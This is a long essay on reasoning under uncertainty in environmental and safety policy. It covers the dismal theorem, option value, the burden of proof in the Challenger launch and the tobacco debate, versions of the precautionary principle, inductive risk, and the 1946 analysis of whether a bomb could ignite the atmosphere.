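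The same mathematics can also count against a precaution. If governments promise to keep warming below a fixed limit, a more sensitive climate would require deeper emissions cuts, and each further cut usually costs more than the last. Uncertainty about sensitivity therefore raises the expected cost of keeping the promise as well as the expected damage from breaking it. Uncertainty about benefits can count against precaution even more. An investor in a new medicine can lose only the money they put in but may gain many times that amount, so they may prefer a wide range of outcomes to a narrow one with the same mean. A supporter of a risky technology could use this argument for going ahead, but only if the possible losses are also limited.

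### The dismal theorem

At 10 °C of warming, Nordhaus's formula gives a loss of about 30% of the world's output. At 20 °C it gives a loss of 131%, which is impossible. The formula was never reliable for this much warming, and no one has observed a world that hot from which to derive a better one.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought this ignorance could matter more than everything economists knew. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he guessed that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was about a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He admitted that these figures were extremely crude, but argued that their crudeness made the danger more serious.

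His argument begins with the difficulty of learning about rare events. Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve, in which extreme results are improbable enough to ignore. An analyst has to estimate the width of the curve from limited observations, hardly any of them extreme. Because that estimate is uncertain, the analyst has to average over all the widths the curve might have, and the wider curves put much more probability on extreme outcomes. The averaged curve therefore has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls too slowly to ignore.

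Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that each further loss hurts people more as they become poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, Y its natural logarithm, and η a number that measures how steeply the pain of loss rises. An extra unit of future consumption is then worth, on average:

average of C^(−η) = average of e^(−ηY)

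If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. If the analyst has to estimate s from data and starts with no firm idea of how large it could be, the average is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the average stays infinite with any finite amount of data.

A simpler example shows how expected harm can be infinite even when every outcome is improbable. Suppose that each further halving of the world's consumption is half as probable as the last, but three times as bad. Each halving then adds one and a half times as much to the expected harm as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If each were only one and a half times as bad as the last, it would add three-quarters as much as the one before, and the total would be finite.

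Weitzman called his result the "dismal theorem". He proposed putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, rather than concluding that governments should spend an infinite amount on preventing climate change. He accepted that the amount worth spending would then depend heavily on that value. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical details.

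Nordhaus thought the dismal theorem rested on very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) illustrates what it would mean with a rule on how far from a fault line people may build. Planners who considered only the sort of earthquake that comes once a century might require a distance of 100 metres. As they considered rarer and larger earthquakes, the required distance would normally soon stop changing much, because those earthquakes are so improbable. If something like the dismal theorem applied, the distance would keep growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, a kilometre and so on, and there would be no best rule.

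One assumption he rejects is that losing everything is infinitely bad. If it were, people ought to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of its hitting the Earth. In practice, societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive. If there is a finite limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, the expected harm is finite too.

Nordhaus also argues that climate sensitivity has an upper limit. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica show how temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, which strengthens the link between the two, so an estimate of sensitivity from this record should be too high. Nordhaus's estimate came to about 11 °C, and he suggests ruling out anything above roughly 12 °C. Weitzman had already answered this kind of argument, writing that even with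 a limit on temperature, nobody knows how much damage high temperatures would do, so the uncertainty about people's welfare would still be almost unlimited.

Nordhaus tried to measure this uncertainty from economic history. Using figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that economic collapses become rarer with size fast enough that the theorem would apply only if η were at least about 4, which he considered higher than people's behaviour normally suggests. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because each of these countries had neighbours that could trade with it or send aid, and because the data include only economies that survived.

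His best objection may be that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes would give no reason to choose one policy over another. A similar problem arises if every policy leaves some chance of catastrophe. For example, governments that cut emissions might rely more on nuclear power, which might carry a tiny risk of a war that destroyed civilisation. Cutting emissions and not cutting them would then both have an infinite expected loss, so the theorem could not be used to choose between them.

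The theorem therefore doesn't justify preventing catastrophe at any price, and arguments from probabilities too small to estimate have further problems. Nordhaus still agrees that rare disasters can dominate a decision and that analysts must include them. When Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated the case with the widest uncertainty, most of the expected damage came from the upper tail, even with Nordhaus's own mild damage formula. An economist who leaves out the tail because its probability is hard to estimate is in effect treating that probability as zero.

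### Waiting to find out

Research reduces the expected damage from warming only if people act differently because of what it finds. Lewandowsky and colleagues say that any reduction in uncertainty will lower the expected damage from unchecked emissions, but this is true only if the best estimate stays the same. In the earlier example, where warming was equally likely to be 1 °C or 5 °C, the expected damage was 3.2%. Once scientists discover which it is, the figure becomes either a gain of 0.1% or a loss of 6.5%, and the average of the two is still 3.2%.

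The best argument for delay is that when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way, waiting can be worthwhile even if acting now looks profitable. Economists call the gain from waiting a *quasi-option value*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming.

Suppose that clearing the forest is worth £100 million. There is a 20% chance that it contains plants that would make it worth £300 million if left standing. Without them, it would be worth £20 million if left standing. Keeping it forever has an expected value of £76 million, so an owner who had to choose today would clear it. But a ten-year survey would show whether the plants are there, and waiting for it would reduce the value of clearing to £95 million. An owner who waits has a 20% chance of £300 million and an 80% chance of £95 million, which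 is worth £136 million on average. This is £36 million more than clearing now, and that difference is the quasi-option value.

The example works because the owner can clear the forest later but cannot bring it back. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) concluded that in such cases an efficient policy will generally restrict the damaging activity. This result holds even for people who don't mind risk, like the owner in the example, who cares only about averages. It is a reason for caution about any irreversible harm, such as the extinction of a species.

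Arrow and Fisher assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise in a straight line. Later economists found cases where the prospect of learning more justifies a larger commitment now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that these cases are rather special and that the original result holds widely. Gollier and Treich argue in *Option Value and Precaution* (2012) that the general case for precaution on these grounds has a weak economic basis because other effects can outweigh it. For example, people who face a more uncertain future may want to pass on more wealth to it.

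The quasi-option value also varies widely in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people placed a high value on the chance to learn more before committing. The survey had only 158 participants, so it is not strong evidence for a large effect elsewhere.

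The argument "no one knows, so let's wait and see" works only if people will know more later, and early enough to use it. Someone who thinks nobody can ever predict the outcome can't use this argument for delay. The information may also come too late. If British officials had insisted on seeing human cases before banning cattle brain from food, they would have waited until 1996, by which time people had been eating infected beef for a decade.

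### Spending that nobody can recover

Precautions can be irreversible too. A power company that fits expensive filters to a coal plant cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (2001) points out in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* that this gives governments a reason to delay, which competes with the reason to act before the damage becomes permanent.

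His example is a pollutant that builds up in the environment and decays by 2% a year. Stopping the emissions costs $2 billion, which nobody can recover. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, scientists will discover that the figure has either fallen to $10 or risen to $30, with equal probability. Future costs and benefits are discounted by 4% a year.

If the government spends $2 billion to act now, it prevents $2.5 billion in damage, a gain of $0.5 billion. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it should act. But it could wait ten years and act only if the damage turned out to be high. Waiting would save an expected $1.330 billion in spending and add an expected $1.243 billion in pollution damage, making it $0.087 billion better than acting now.

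The result changes if the pollution decays at a rate of 1% instead of 2%. Delay would then do more damage, and acting now would be better by $0.162 billion. Knowing that the harm or the spending is irreversible doesn't settle whether to act now without an estimate of how large each effect is.

Pindyck then makes the future damage more uncertain. It will be either zero or $40 per ton, instead of $10 or $30, so the average is still $20. The advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. If the damage turns out to be high, the government will spend the $2 billion under either plan. Waiting helps only if the damage turns out to be low, because the government then avoids paying for a precaution it didn't need. The lower that damage might be, the more there is to gain by waiting.

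This seems to contradict Lewandowsky and colleagues, who found that more uncertainty around the same average strengthened the case for cutting emissions. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions. In Pindyck's example, damage rises in a straight line with the amount of pollution and with the cost per ton, so a wider spread of possible costs around the same average does not raise the expected damage. Lewandowsky and colleagues assume that damage is convex, meaning it rises at an increasing rate, and they calculate the cost of continuing to emit without considering whether governments might learn more and act later. Saphores and Carr modeled uncertainty about the environment itself. They found no simple effect when the uncertainty was small, but when it was large enough, they found that emissions cuts should begin immediately.

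The argument for delay is weaker when a precaution is reversible. In Pindyck's original example, acting now would be better than waiting if the government could recover more than about three-quarters of the $2 billion should the damage turn out to be low. Governments can also take cheap measures while they wait to decide on expensive ones. In 1989, Britain banned cattle brain and spinal cord from human food, which it could have reversed if the evidence had been reassuring, unlike a decision to slaughter every cow in the country.

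## Who must supply the proof

Calculating when to act requires estimates, which people can dispute for years. During the dispute, a product must be either on sale or off the market. The *burden of proof* determines which, because the side that carries it loses if neither side can prove its case.

In the United States, a company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But under a 1994 law, a company can generally sell a dietary supplement until the agency shows that it is unsafe. Supplements containing ephedra, a plant stimulant taken for weight loss, stayed on sale until the agency banned them in 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks and strokes. If a company had presented the same capsules as a new medicine, they would have been off the market from the start, even though regulators would have known just as much about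 them.

The *standard of proof* is how strong the proof has to be. The higher it is, the more the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence gives a 30% chance that a product is harmful. If the standard is "more likely than not", the product stays on sale whoever carries the burden, because critics can't show that it is harmful and the maker can show that it is safe. If the standard is 95%, neither side can meet it, so the product stays on sale if the critics carry the burden and is withdrawn if the maker does. At that standard, the outcome depends on who carries the burden whenever the probability of harm is between 5% and 95%.

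People who object that nobody has proved a harm are often asking for near certainty. They may then win the argument only because everyone assumes the other side must supply the proof.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, normally had to show NASA that the rockets were ready to fly. On the evening of 27 January 1986, they instead had to show that the rockets were not ready.

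Thiokol built the space shuttle's boosters in segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep the burning gas in. The day before Challenger's launch, the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch, a year before. On that flight, hot gas had got past the first ring in two of the joints, and in one of them it had blackened the grease nearly a third of the way round.

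Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the recovered boosters, thought the cold was to blame. Cold rubber is harder, so a ring takes longer to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The joint also opens slightly as the rocket fires, and after about 170 milliseconds the backup ring, too, becomes less likely to seal.

According to testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the engineers put their case to NASA in a teleconference, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. In an account on the Online Ethics Center's website, Boisjoly recalls that people asked him several times to quantify his concerns. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. When someone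 pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that the damage on the colder flight was much worse.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. NASA also had some evidence from two laboratory tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, although the testers had used a special rig and not a real joint.

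Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers rejoined the call at about 11 p.m., said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. The next morning, gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

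The data were inconclusive. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that they were "not totally conclusive", but that some of them showed things going in the wrong direction. At a normal review, that uncertainty would have been a reason not to launch, because Thiokol could not show that the joints would work so far below 53°F, but that night it became a reason to launch. Lund testified that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work", and that he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

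No data could have met the demand for certainty. Challenger's boosters had six joints of this type, and five of them held on the day of the launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission that investigated the accident, pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved that all six would fail, he would have been wrong about five.

Mulloy made a fair point about the proposed limit when he told the Commission that a permanent rule against launching below 53°F might have grounded the shuttle until April, which would have been expensive. But NASA could have waited for warmer weather that week without adopting a permanent rule. Under the threshold rule, a short delay is worthwhile even if the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew is very small.

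McDonald also understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy answered that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even if the motor stood for hours at 100 below zero. The rubber rings could therefore be far below the limit while the propellant was still well within it.

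### The flights without damage

Before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. There were seven, at temperatures ranging from 53°F to 75°F, and they showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission pointed out that the managers had left out the flights without damage. With those included, the record was:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
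|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Looking only at the seven damaged flights, three of which were warm, makes warm launches seem about as dangerous as cold ones, because it leaves out the 17 warm flights without damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The people on the call had these figures or could easily have got them.

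The Commission went further and said that damage was almost certain below 65°F. Four flights are too few to establish that. Even if only half of cold launches caused damage, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of seeing it on all four.

Damage to a ring was also much less serious than losing the shuttle. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 earlier launches to estimate how the chance of O-ring damage changed with temperature and how likely that damage was to cause a disaster. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature they used for the Challenger launch, and would have been about 2% at 60°F.

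The 13% is uncertain because no shuttle had flown at close to 31°F. Another statistician, Michael Lavine, objected in 1991 that the data could not support a confident extrapolation so far below 53°F. But even a 1% chance would have justified waiting for a warmer day. NASA had long resisted this kind of calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

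### The tobacco industry's demand for proof

Nobody at Thiokol or NASA wanted Challenger to fail, and they would learn within minutes of the launch if they were wrong. Smoking takes decades to cause lung cancer, and cigarette companies made money in the meantime, so demanding proof was very valuable to them even if they expected to lose the argument eventually.

On 4 January 1954, American tobacco companies and trade associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They were responding to reports that researchers had given mice cancer with tobacco tar. In the text, which *TIRC Announced* reproduces, the companies said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that experts disagreed about the cause. They added that critics had blamed tobacco for practically every human disease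 over the centuries and abandoned the charges one by one "for lack of evidence". They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and they promised to pay for research.

There was already good evidence against them. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had reported on 649 men with lung cancer in British hospitals. Only two were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 similar patients who had other diseases. This made the question much less open than the advertisement suggested, though it did not prove that smoking was the cause.

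Tobacco companies could demand proof that nobody could supply. The most direct test would be to choose people at random, make half of them smoke for thirty years and count the deaths in each group, which no researcher could do. Researchers had to rely instead on animal experiments, whose results might not apply to people, and on statistics about smokers, who might differ from non-smokers in other ways. Each study had a weakness, so a critic who considered them one at a time could call every one inconclusive.

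This is a mistake even if the criticism of each study is fair. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that smoking causes cancer and then sees five independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. One study alone would raise the probability only to 25%. Together, the five have a likelihood ratio of 243 and would raise it to about 96%. This calculation works only if the studies have different weaknesses, as experiments on mice and surveys of patients do.

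Internal papers show that some people in the industry understood the value of doubt. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson declared in a 1969 document that "Doubt is our product". The document described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and as a way of "establishing a controversy". By then the United States Surgeon General had been warning for five years that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The company did not have to persuade smokers that the warning was wrong, because many would keep smoking as long as they thought the experts were still arguing.

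Three years later Fred Panzer, who worked on public relations for the industry's Tobacco Institute, described a "holding strategy" that the industry had followed for nearly twenty years. In a memo that SourceWatch quotes, he said this meant "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and calling for more research as the only way to settle the question. The industry could leave smokers to conclude for themselves that cigarettes were safe.

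One of the best criticisms came from S. J. Green, chief scientist and board member of British American Tobacco (BAT), which owned Brown & Williamson. *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality half a century ago* (Glantz, 2026) quotes an internal paper in which Green complained that the industry had "retreated behind impossible demands for 'scientific proof'". He pointed out that law and politics had never required such proof as a basis for action, and thought the results would be disastrous if they did. In 1980, after leaving the company, he said on the BBC programme *Panorama* that he was quite sure smoking was a major factor in lung cancer.

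Green still thought that statistics could not support a claim for damages by a particular smoker. A Scottish judge took a similar view in 2005, in a suit against Imperial Tobacco by the widow of Alfred McTear, a smoker. *Scottish court dismisses a historic smoker's suit* (Friedman and Daynard, 2007) reports that the judge found no scientific proof that smoking had caused McTear's lung cancer, and accepted that epidemiology, the statistical study of disease in populations, was not an adequate basis for concluding that it had.

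This conclusion seems too strong, although it is reasonable to ask for different evidence about one person than about a population. If smokers get lung cancer at ten times the rate of otherwise similar non-smokers, about nine in ten of their cases would not have happened without smoking. If we know nothing else about a smoker with lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused it is therefore about 90%. A civil court normally requires only a probability above 50%.

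### Scientific certainty as a tactic

In 2008, the sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson named this way of arguing "Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods", or SCAMs. They point out that science rarely provides certainty, because most findings are probabilities with some ambiguity left in them, especially on new questions. So if opponents of regulation can establish the rule that an agency may not act until the science is certain, they can defeat or postpone most regulations, often by decades, even while admitting that the evidence points towards harm.

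A regulator can find a demand for certainty hard to refuse because it sounds like a request for good science. Scientists are trained to say what they don't know, so an honest scientist who is asked "are you certain?" will say no. But the regulator needs to know whether the evidence is strong enough to act on, and someone who asks only about certainty never has to say how strong it would need to be. One way to test whether the demand is sincere is to ask what result would satisfy the person making it, and whether any feasible study could produce that result.

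Lewandowsky, Pancost and Ballard (2015) apply the idea to the oil company Exxon in *Uncertainty is Exxon's friend, but it's not ours*. The company's own scientists began warning executives about climate change in the late 1970s, but when governments started to discuss cutting emissions in the early 1990s, Exxon emphasised doubts about the science. They think appeals to uncertainty work because listeners take uncertainty to mean that the problem may be smaller than expected, and forget that it could also be larger.

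Delay can also have other causes. Berridge (2006), in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, argues that the history is more complicated than the usual story of denial and delay. The tobacco industry did influence the government's response in 1950s Britain, but through closer relations with ministers and officials than American companies had. Tobacco was also financially important to the country, and a government that depends on cigarette tax has its own reason to hope that the evidence is weak.

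### Motives and evidence

Someone who profits from doubt about a risk may still be right to doubt it. If a cigarette company would say "the evidence is inconclusive" whether or not cigarettes were dangerous, its statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it is not a sign of either safety or danger. Listeners should look at the evidence instead. The same applies to people who now compare AI companies' lobbying with the tobacco industry's.

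In the 1950s, some scientists doubted the link between smoking and lung cancer for reasons unrelated to selling cigarettes. The newspaper report *Causes of Lung Cancer* records that in 1955 Wilhelm Hueper, a senior scientist at America's National Cancer Institute, did not believe smoking was a major cause of the disease and found "defects and inconsistencies" in the evidence. Hueper was not sympathetic to big companies, and had spent much of his career warning that industrial chemicals caused cancer. He was wrong about smoking, but examining his motives would not have shown that.

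R. A. Fisher, the most influential statistician of his time, was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. He suggested that some people might inherit both a desire to smoke and a tendency to get lung cancer, in which case smoking and lung cancer would be correlated even if smoking were harmless. This was a serious possibility whoever was paying him, and the useful response was to check whether it could explain the figures.

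Jerome Cornfield and colleagues did this in 1959. Suppose smokers get lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, entirely because of a hidden trait. Even in the case most favourable to Fisher, where only people with the trait get the disease, each group's cancer rate would be proportional to the share of its members who have the trait. The trait would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it. Nobody had found such a trait, and one that divided smokers from non-smokers so sharply would have been hard to miss.

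### The precautionary principle

If people can exploit a rule that makes critics prove harm, one remedy is to change the rule. The *precautionary principle* is a family of proposals for doing so. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

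This is a weak form of the principle. It rules out one argument for delay but does not require anyone to act. Governments may still delay because a measure costs too much or the evidence of a threat is too weak. It also doesn't specify who must prove what. Andone and Lomelí Hernández cite a similar ruling by the European Court of Justice on the ban on British beef exports during the BSE crisis. The court held that where there is uncertainty about risks to health, European institutions may take protective measures before the risks are fully apparent. The ruling allowed the ban but did not require it.

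Stronger forms of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) said that an activity should not proceed where people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects. Scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 said that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. The strongest form forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until whoever wants to do it has shown that it is safe.

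The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak form, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that the strong form forbids everything. Nuclear power might cause a terrible accident, so the principle forbids a government to allow it. But if the government bans it, power companies may burn more coal, and the smoke may kill people, so the principle forbids the ban too. It also forbids leaving things as they are, because that carries risks as well.

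Germany's experience suggests that this matters in practice. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations, and coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost output. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear dangers that come easily to mind, such as a recent accident. They mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit, and they tend to assume that natural things are safe. If a country delays a new medicine for five years, people will hear about the side effects that the delay prevented, but nobody can name the patients the medicine would have saved.

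The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that the precautionary principle does not have to cover every risk. He bases it on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and limits it to situations that meet three conditions taken from John Rawls. The people deciding must be unable to put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, care little about what they might gain beyond the worst result of the safest option, and face outcomes they could not accept under the other options. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, to rule out fantasies.

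Suppose a town has an adequate well but could switch to a slightly cheaper one beside an old waste dump, and nobody knows what is in the dump. Switching would save a little money but might poison the town's children. This case meets Gardiner's conditions, so the town should keep its old well. It would not meet them if the old well were running dry, because then both options could end in disaster. Sunstein's nuclear example probably doesn't meet them either, since both choices may kill people and analysts can estimate at least some of the probabilities.

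Gardiner's version avoids the contradiction but covers far fewer cases. People are also likely to end up arguing about which outcomes are realistic. Calling a disaster unrealistic means saying that its probability is very low, so people need to know something about probabilities before they can apply a rule meant for cases where they don't. The condition about gains is also difficult, because a bit more growth may matter little to a rich country but a lot to a poor one.

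In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that a usable version of the principle has to state how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it is required, and what precaution to take. It must also be consistent, meaning that it must not forbid the precaution it recommends. If several precautions pass this test, people should prefer the least costly one.

Suppose a government adopts a rule to act whenever there is a scientifically plausible way for something to cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, it proposes a carbon tax to limit climate change. Critics say the tax might reduce growth, which is a real harm, but Steel's test is whether there is a plausible way for the tax to cause a catastrophe. If there isn't, the rule recommends the tax without also forbidding it. If the government instead proposed to ban all fossil fuels within a month, the ban could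 itself cause famine, so the same rule would forbid it.

Sunstein attacks a rule that required action on the slightest suspicion of harm, and such a rule would fail the test almost every time. But a government could also get round the test by asking for more evidence until it no longer had to act. To prevent this, Steel also requires that scientific uncertainty not be a reason for inaction against serious threats.

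I think the best replies to Sunstein succeed against the claim that every precautionary principle contradicts itself.

 Neither removes the need for judgement, because someone still has to decide which threats are serious and how much evidence of them is enough.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot answer this question from the evidence alone. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner said that the strength required should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

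The effect on the standard of proof is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that a chemical is harmful, M the cost of missing a real harm and F the cost of a false alarm. A regulator who treats the chemical as harmless faces an expected cost of p × M, and one who treats it as harmful faces (1 − p) × F. It is better to treat it as harmful when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10% if missing a harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The same formula explains why criminal courts require so much proof. The eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The presumption of innocence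 is therefore a poor model for chemicals, unless wrongly banning one is also much worse than wrongly allowing it.

Scientists often use a standard that nobody chose with these consequences in mind. Many design their studies to have a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that is. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who popularised the second figure, reasoned that a false alarm was typically about four times as serious as a miss. That may be sensible for a psychologist testing a new theory, but for someone testing whether a chemical causes birth defects, a miss is probably more serious than a false alarm.

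Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a chemical has a 10% probability of being harmful and leave the regulator to weigh the consequences. This division of labour is attractive and would stop scientists from building undisclosed preferences into their conclusions. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and could be wrong about that too.

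Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She described a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and looked for liver tumours. Two other groups of pathologists later examined the same slides, and all three counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who counts those as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who doesn't. Scientists make choices like this before anyone calculates a probability, and the regulator may never hear about them.

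Douglas limits the role of values so that her argument doesn't let companies demand more evidence whenever a finding would cost them money. The consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but they can't count as evidence. A cigarette company may point out that a false alarm would put farmers out of work, and a regulator should include that loss in F. But that loss doesn't make cigarettes any less likely to cause cancer, and the regulator must also include the smokers' deaths in M.

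Jeffrey's division of labour can still work in part. The pathologists could report two counts, one with the borderline slides and one without, so the regulator can see how much depends on them. This becomes harder when a regulator relies on hundreds of studies, each with many such choices, and has time to read only the summaries.

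## When ignorance is used to argue for danger

A regulator who would much rather raise a false alarm than miss a real harm should act on a fairly low probability of harm. People who give warnings sometimes go further and conclude that a disaster is a serious threat because nobody can rule it out.

The second traditional form of the ignorance argument concludes that P is true because nobody knows that P is false, and it has the same gap as the first. Nobody can rule out a harm with a probability of 20% or one with a probability of one in a trillion, so saying that a harm can't be ruled out doesn't help anyone tell the two apart. Setting the probability at 50% for lack of a better number leads to the same contradictions as in the cube factory example.

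Unknown facts can also be good news. A chemist who hasn't studied a new compound doesn't know how it might damage the liver or whether the body destroys it within minutes. Nobody can rule out that a new vaccine will cause some disease in thirty years, or that it will prevent one. Someone who counts only the unknown harms can find a reason to forbid anything, which was Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle.

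A warning is easier to assess when someone can say how the harm would happen, because other people can then check whether it would. Physicists checked two fears about the end of the world this way and found good evidence against the danger in both cases. They also got at least one calculation about a bomb badly wrong, despite being confident in it.

### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set the air on fire (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to see his colleague Arthur Compton about it. In Compton's later account, retold in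 Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they also worried about the hydrogen in the oceans.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the answer in a report of August 1946. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy. At extreme temperatures, electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of it escapes because air is transparent to it. If the air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

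Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. According to an August 2026 essay, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, they assumed that every collision hard enough to overcome the nuclei's electrical repulsion would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release as much energy as the most powerful reaction they considered at all common.

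Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The losses were thousands of times the gains at lower temperatures, but the ratio shrank as the air got hotter, falling to a minimum of about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees. A factor of 1.6 would be alarming if it were the only protection, but that temperature is roughly a thousand times hotter than the centre of an atomic bomb.

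The bomb would also have to heat a great deal of air. The particles that carry the energy of fusion travel about 57 metres through air before losing it, so a smaller fireball would lose too much energy to keep going. According to the essay, the first atomic bomb fell short of heating that much air by a factor of about a hundred million. Konopinski and his colleagues wrote in their abstract, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, that the bombs would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. They added that even then the electrons would lose further energy by colliding with light, making a chain reaction impossible.

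Later measurements indicate that nitrogen nuclei are probably less than half as likely to fuse as the report assumed, which would at least double the smallest safety margin, to more than 3.

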